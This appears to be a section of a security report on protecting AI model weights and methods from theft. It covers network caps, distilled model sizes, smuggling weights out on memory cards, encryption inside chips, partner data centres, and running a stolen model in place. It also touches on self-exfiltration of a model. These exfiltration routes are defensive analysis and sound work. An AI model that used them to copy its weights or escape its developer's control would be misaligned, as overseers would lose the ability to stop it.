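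### Stealing the method

The smallest target is knowledge of how to build the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Weights can stay on a few secured servers, but insights are also in documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. They can leak through a conversation, a conference talk or a screen visible to visitors.

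The method behind R1-Zero, which DeepSeek published, shows how little there is to carry. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and a simple program gives each a reward for being correct and properly laid out. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

A page of text explaining this would take up about 3 KB, which would cross the boundary in a fifth of a second at 1.4 GB a day. A researcher could also explain it in conversation.

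Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways for an attacker to obtain insights. The experts they consulted thought that recruiting or manipulating people was highly feasible for every class of attacker, from the least to the most capable. The report's main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the strictest levels, researchers would work in shielded rooms, be vetted to government standards and accept limits on travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to harm productivity more than securing weights does, because it restricts people's daily work.

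Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who stole methods representing a year of that progress could train an equally good model with about a third of the computing. That average covers progress across the field, and one company's secrets would probably be worth less. The thief would also still have to train the model, which means finding the data and chips and paying for the training run.

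### Whether useful models are getting smaller

A cap would also be less useful if strong models could fit into small files. In 2024, researchers at Tsinghua University proposed a "densing law" that describes such a trend. They define a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its test scores, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. Among open models, the highest density doubled about every three and a half months. If this continued for two years, a file of about 9 GB could match the test scores of today's 1 TB model.

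RAND's figure for computing implies a much slower decline in model size. Under the Chinchilla rule, the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. Halving the compute shrinks the model by a factor of only 1.4. After two years, matching the 1 TB model would still take about 350 GB. One reason for the gap is that developers now train small models on far more text than the rule recommends, including text generated by larger models, which gives the small models more ability per parameter.

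Comparisons between old and new models support the faster trend on some tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 92 percent on a set of school mathematics problems in 2023. The Qwen model that Morris and colleagues fine-tuned did about as well at 15 GB, roughly 1/240 of the 3.6 TB that Brown and colleagues assumed for a model like GPT-4. Sukthanker and Cameron's compressed 14-billion-parameter model solved 94.8 percent of a harder set and would take under an hour to transfer out at 100 GB a day.

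Small models catch up more in some subjects than in others. DeepSeek's smallest student model tripled GPT-4o's score on competition mathematics, but it scored 33.8 percent on science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9 percent, and did about half as well at programming. Morris and colleagues note that the Qwen models' original training may have included similar mathematics problems.

The strongest open models grew from 671 billion parameters (DeepSeek-R1) to 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) in 18 months. When DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models of different sizes, those with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on competition mathematics, while those with 32 billion or more improved substantially. Size still seems to help a company reach a new level of ability first, even if smaller models can match part of it later.

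### What a threshold in bytes can protect

The next table shows how long a thief with the whole connection would need to copy out each target under a cap of 100 GB a day and under the two-year cap of 1.4 GB a day.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 100 GB a day | At 1.4 GB a day | What else he needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1 TB | 10 days | 2 years | Chips to run the model |
| Changes from V3's base to R1-Zero | 237 GB | 2.4 days | 5.6 months | The exact base model |
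| The 32-billion-parameter student | 64 GB | 15 hours | 46 days | Chips to run it |
| The text that trained the students | 8.6 GB | 2 hours | 6 days | An open model and chips to train it |
| A large adapter | 200 MB | 3 minutes | 3.4 hours | The exact base model |
| A page describing a method | 3 KB | under a second | under a second | Data, chips and a full training run |

Too little plutonium cannot make a bomb, but a thief who steals less than the full weights can still end up with a useful model by supplying the rest. Two thefts of the same size can also differ greatly in value, since a 200 MB adapter is useful only to someone who has the base model. A company therefore cannot set a size below which every theft is harmless.

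A company can still set its cap on outgoing data with a particular file in mind, and that file should be the smallest model it wants to protect at the site. A cap of 1.2 GB a day would delay the theft of DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 865 GB, for about two years. If the same servers held a closed model the size of V4 Flash, at 160 GB, a thief could take it in less than five months. Companies often make such smaller versions by distilling their best model, so an intruder wouldn't have to do the distilling himself. Keeping the smaller models behind a separate connection would allow a tighter cap on each connection.

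For a large closed model with an unpublished base, the cap still forces the thief to settle for less than the full model or do much of the work himself. A rival company may accept that, since a cheaper model with most of the same coding ability can win customers. How much the cap reduces the danger from misuse depends on the ability. DeepSeek moved much of R1's skill in mathematics into other models with a few gigabytes of text, and an equally narrow dangerous skill might be as easy to move. A skill that draws on broad knowledge would probably require a much larger transfer.

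## Ways out that a network cap does not cover

A network cap, however tight, limits only data sent over the network. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, points out that weights have to leave through the internet connection only if a data centre's physical security is perfect. Otherwise someone can carry them out. The company itself may also send a copy to a less secure site, and an intruder can use the model where it is without copying it.

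### A terabyte in a pocket

A memory card made for phones and cameras can hold a file that takes ten days to cross a connection capped at 100 GB a day. Sandisk, an American maker of flash memory, sells a microSD card that holds 2 TB, weighs 0.26 grams and measures 15 by 11 by 1 millimetres. The 1.56 TB Kimi K3 download fits on one of these cards. A significant quantity of plutonium weighs about 30,000 times as much as the card.

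The card can write at most 150 MB per second, so copying 1 TB to it takes almost two hours. Data-centre drives are faster. One from the Japanese manufacturer Kioxia holds 122.88 TB, weighs at most 150 grams and writes 2.7 GB per second. Kimi K3 could be copied to it in ten minutes, and it has room for 78 copies. Kioxia also lists a version with twice the capacity.

Leonid Smirnov, who stole uranium from Luch a vial at a time, would have needed about 500 trips to collect a significant quantity, while a thief can carry model weights out on a memory card in one trip. Flash memory also gives off no radiation, so a radiation detector at the gate, which might have caught Smirnov, would not detect it. X-ray machines and metal detectors can find a drive, but a memory card weighing a quarter of a gram is easy to miss.

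### Keeping storage inside

Greenblatt's plan in the Redwood Research post would have departing staff searched and let nothing except people leave the building. Inside, staff would work in groups of perhaps five and watch each other. Greenblatt thought maintenance visits might be rare enough to make this affordable. The searches could still miss storage devices without metal parts, but Greenblatt thought it was useful to force thieves to use more exotic equipment.

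The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has similar rules for the rooms that contain its protected network. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and one of them must escort any visitor, including a supplier's technician. People enter and leave through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. The rooms have no windows, except where safety codes require them, and wireless devices are forbidden.

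A second person in the room can see someone pocket a drive but may not notice a command typed on a keyboard, so the draft also requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights or their encryption keys. The US National Security Agency adopted a similar rule after Edward Snowden leaked its files, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Blocking or removing unused server ports also helps, since a smuggled card is useless with nowhere to plug it in.

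Drives also routinely leave data centres when they fail, go back to the manufacturer under warranty, or are retired. Overwriting a full 122.88 TB drive takes more than 12 hours, and may be impossible if the drive is broken. Kioxia sells versions that encrypt everything they store, so destroying a short key makes the whole drive unreadable. This protects a discarded drive but not one in use, because an unlocked drive decrypts the data for whoever controls the server.

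Thiergart and colleagues want to close that gap by letting only the AI chip decrypt the weights, using a key held in a component that the rest of the server cannot read. The weights would stay encrypted on the drives and in the server's ordinary memory, so anyone who took a drive, or even controlled the server, would get a terabyte of data they could not read. The protection would then depend on keeping the key inside the chip, because the key is so small that a network cap would not stop someone from sending it out.

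Chips on sale in early 2026 did not meet this requirement. Besides being weak against physical attack, they cannot stop an intruder from combining several permitted operations to get data out, according to the draft. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, where he wrote that such security features did not yet work at the scale of production models and that nobody had tested them enough against serious attackers.

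### Copies that have to travel

A cap works only at a boundary that the weights never need to cross, but each new site that runs a model needs its own copy. At 100 GB a day, sending Kimi K3 from a capped site to another would take nearly sixteen days and leave none of the allowance for customers. The company can exempt such transfers from the cap, but an intruder who gains control of that faster channel can use it too.

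Weights can also be carried out on physical media. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the company's o3 model, for installation on a supercomputer called Venado. This account comes from Keating (2026), *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, as quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that August that o3 was running on Venado, on a classified network.

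Greenblatt suggested that a company could do something similar between its own sites. The company could train a model in one data centre with an extremely low network cap, then carry the finished weights on a drive to the data centre that serves customers. Encrypting the drive, as the SL5 draft requires, makes it less valuable to a thief, as long as the key travels separately.

An armed escort is practical for one delivery to a government laboratory. A company that releases six models a year, trains them all at one site, and serves them from that site and nine others would have to make at least 54 deliveries a year. It would also have to trust whoever receives the weights, and many of the data centres belong to other companies.

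### The dispute over partner data centres

Anthropic runs Claude in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In November 2025 a critic argued that this breached the company's own security policy. Under the policy's AI Safety Level 3 (a level on Anthropic's scale, not RAND's), the company committed to being highly protected against most attempts to steal its weights, including those by corporate espionage teams.

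The critic reasoned that the three cloud companies compete with Anthropic and could have such teams of their own. With a senior executive's approval, a team could get almost unlimited physical access to machines holding the weights, and the same company would control the cameras and access logs. A competent team could then probably extract the weights. The critic put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worthwhile in the following year at only about 6 percent, but argued that Anthropic had promised protection against a whole class of attackers, however likely they were to act.

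Anthropic's deputy head of security replied that the company's protections covered every place where it deployed its models, including clouds, but would not discuss particular partners. He later pointed to a May 2025 policy change that excluded "sophisticated insiders", which the policy defined as insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. If a cloud provider's employees count as insiders, the policy does not promise protection against many of the people the critic was worried about.

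The critic thought almost any reader would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. That would exclude perhaps 50 to 100 people, but counting everyone with access at the providers could raise the number to 2,000 or 3,000. A second Anthropic employee disputed those numbers and said he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights themselves. On his reading, the promise still covered cloud staff who could reach the machines but lacked that authorisation. He believed Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he did not know in full how it had checked its partners' controls.

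The technical question is whether someone with physical access to a server can read the data it is processing. One participant in the discussion cited Amazon's Nitro system, which gives Amazon's staff no way to reach customers' data, whatever their privileges. An outside security firm had reviewed the design and found no gaps in those claims. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such hardware, and that Anthropic itself had published a list of protections that most data centres still lacked. According to the SL5 draft, makers of commercial AI chips do not design them to resist physical attack, which partly supports the critic.

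Neither side produced evidence that could settle the matter in public. Anthropic (2026) released a new version of the policy the following February.

A network cap at a partner's site can slow a hacker who breaks in from outside, but the partner owns the cables and employs the guards, so a partner's executive who wanted the weights could have the cap raised or a drive removed. To rule this out, Anthropic would need chips that keep the weights secret from the owner of the building, or its own staff and equipment at every site.

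### Using the model where it is

An intruder who controls the servers can run a model where it is, with the filters against dangerous answers switched off, whereas plutonium in a vault is no use to someone who cannot take it out.

A network cap limits how much an intruder can send out, but not how much work he can have the model do. A single DeepSeek-R1 server at full speed writes more than 80 times as much text as a cap of 1.4 GB a day lets out. An intruder could have the model use most of its output for reasoning and take only the conclusions. A finished piece of attack software or the answer to a research problem may take up a few kilobytes.

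The AI safety researcher Jan Leike, quoted in *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration*, proposes as a rule of thumb that a company controls a model if the model runs on the company's servers, which the company can shut down. Once a copy is running elsewhere, the company has to ask someone else to stop it, and they may not answer or cooperate.

But the company has to notice the misuse before it can act. In the 2026 incident with Anthropic's data-labelling contractors, noticing took about two weeks. In that time, even a cap of 1.4 GB a day lets out nearly 10 billion tokens, more than twice as much text as DeepSeek used to train its student models.

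Greenblatt guessed that a company could make it hard for sustained unauthorised use to go undetected indefinitely, but did not find the available ideas for tracking every use of a model especially compelling. In the SL5 design, an intruder who wanted to misuse the model would have to get around the ban on unsigned software and then get the model's answers out of an isolated network.

### Whether forcing a physical theft is a gain

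Greenblatt said it would be a "big win" if a network cap forced attackers to resort to physical theft, even though they might still bribe staff, drill through a wall or tamper with the building during construction. Thiergart and colleagues plan on the same basis, and much of their draft covers buildings, staff and hardware suppliers.

There is good reason to count this as progress. A hacker can work from a country that will not extradite him and use the same software flaw to attack many data centres at once, while a physical theft puts someone at risk of arrest and usually yields access to only one site at a time. Brundage observes that serious attacks typically exploit software or deceive people, and that few involve breaking into a deep vault. He argues that good design could make weights more like the contents of such a vault, while still letting ordinary questions in and answers out.

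Brundage's examples are nuclear weapons, which governments keep both guarded and ready for use, and the private keys that underpin secure websites, some of which would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. The keys are the closer comparison because they are in regular use. But Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, told AI Frontiers that a key can sign 100 million messages without being exposed. He knew of no equally reliable way to connect a model to the internet without risking its secrets. Researchers have already recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it questions.

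Some people doubt that anyone can protect a file in constant use from a top intelligence service. In a discussion of RAND's highest security level, one sceptic wrote that it was unreasonable to expect such protection to last two years, and that security strict enough to work would practically shut a company down. He preferred to prepare for the consequences of a theft, but doubted that companies would, because they would first have to accept that their defences would probably fail.

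The record of government espionage gives the sceptics some support. Brundage, who rejects their conclusion, cites the Chinese theft of millions of security-clearance applications from the US government and the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The applications were stolen over a network, and a cap is designed to slow that kind of theft. Natanz is more worrying for a design that relies on isolation, although the saboteurs had to get only a small program into the plant, whereas someone stealing weights would have to get a terabyte out.

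According to AI Frontiers, RAND describes the strongest attackers as trying several routes at once. Hackers attack the network while intelligence officers recruit employees, and other specialists tamper with hardware before delivery or study a building's electrical emissions. A physical raid is the last resort. A network cap removes one of these routes, and the next easiest is probably through an employee who already has a pass, as in most thefts of nuclear material.

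The benefit of a cap therefore depends on how many people can get near the weights. Nevo says that most work at an AI company does not require reading the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. Brundage considers it unworkable to require government clearance for everyone at American AI companies, because so many essential staff are foreign citizens. But a small maintenance crew is easier to vet. The SL5 draft leaves open whether a private company can vet even that crew well enough, and suggests that government help may be necessary.

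Defences have to improve as models become more expensive to train, even if attackers' skills stay the same, because a government facing a $3 billion training bill could rationally spend $2 billion on a theft. Brundage's goal is to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it. The Stuxnet attack on Natanz reportedly cost about $1 billion, which is also the largest attacker budget assumed in the SL5 draft. Brundage expected training runs to cost more than that soon.

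At the end of 2026, physical theft was not yet the only way to take the leading developers' weights. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that puts both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is enough to keep out criminal gangs but not skilled government hackers. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic's new policy cites RAND's view that the fifth level is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Until companies get closer to that level, a foreign intelligence service may be able to take the weights without sending anyone to the building.
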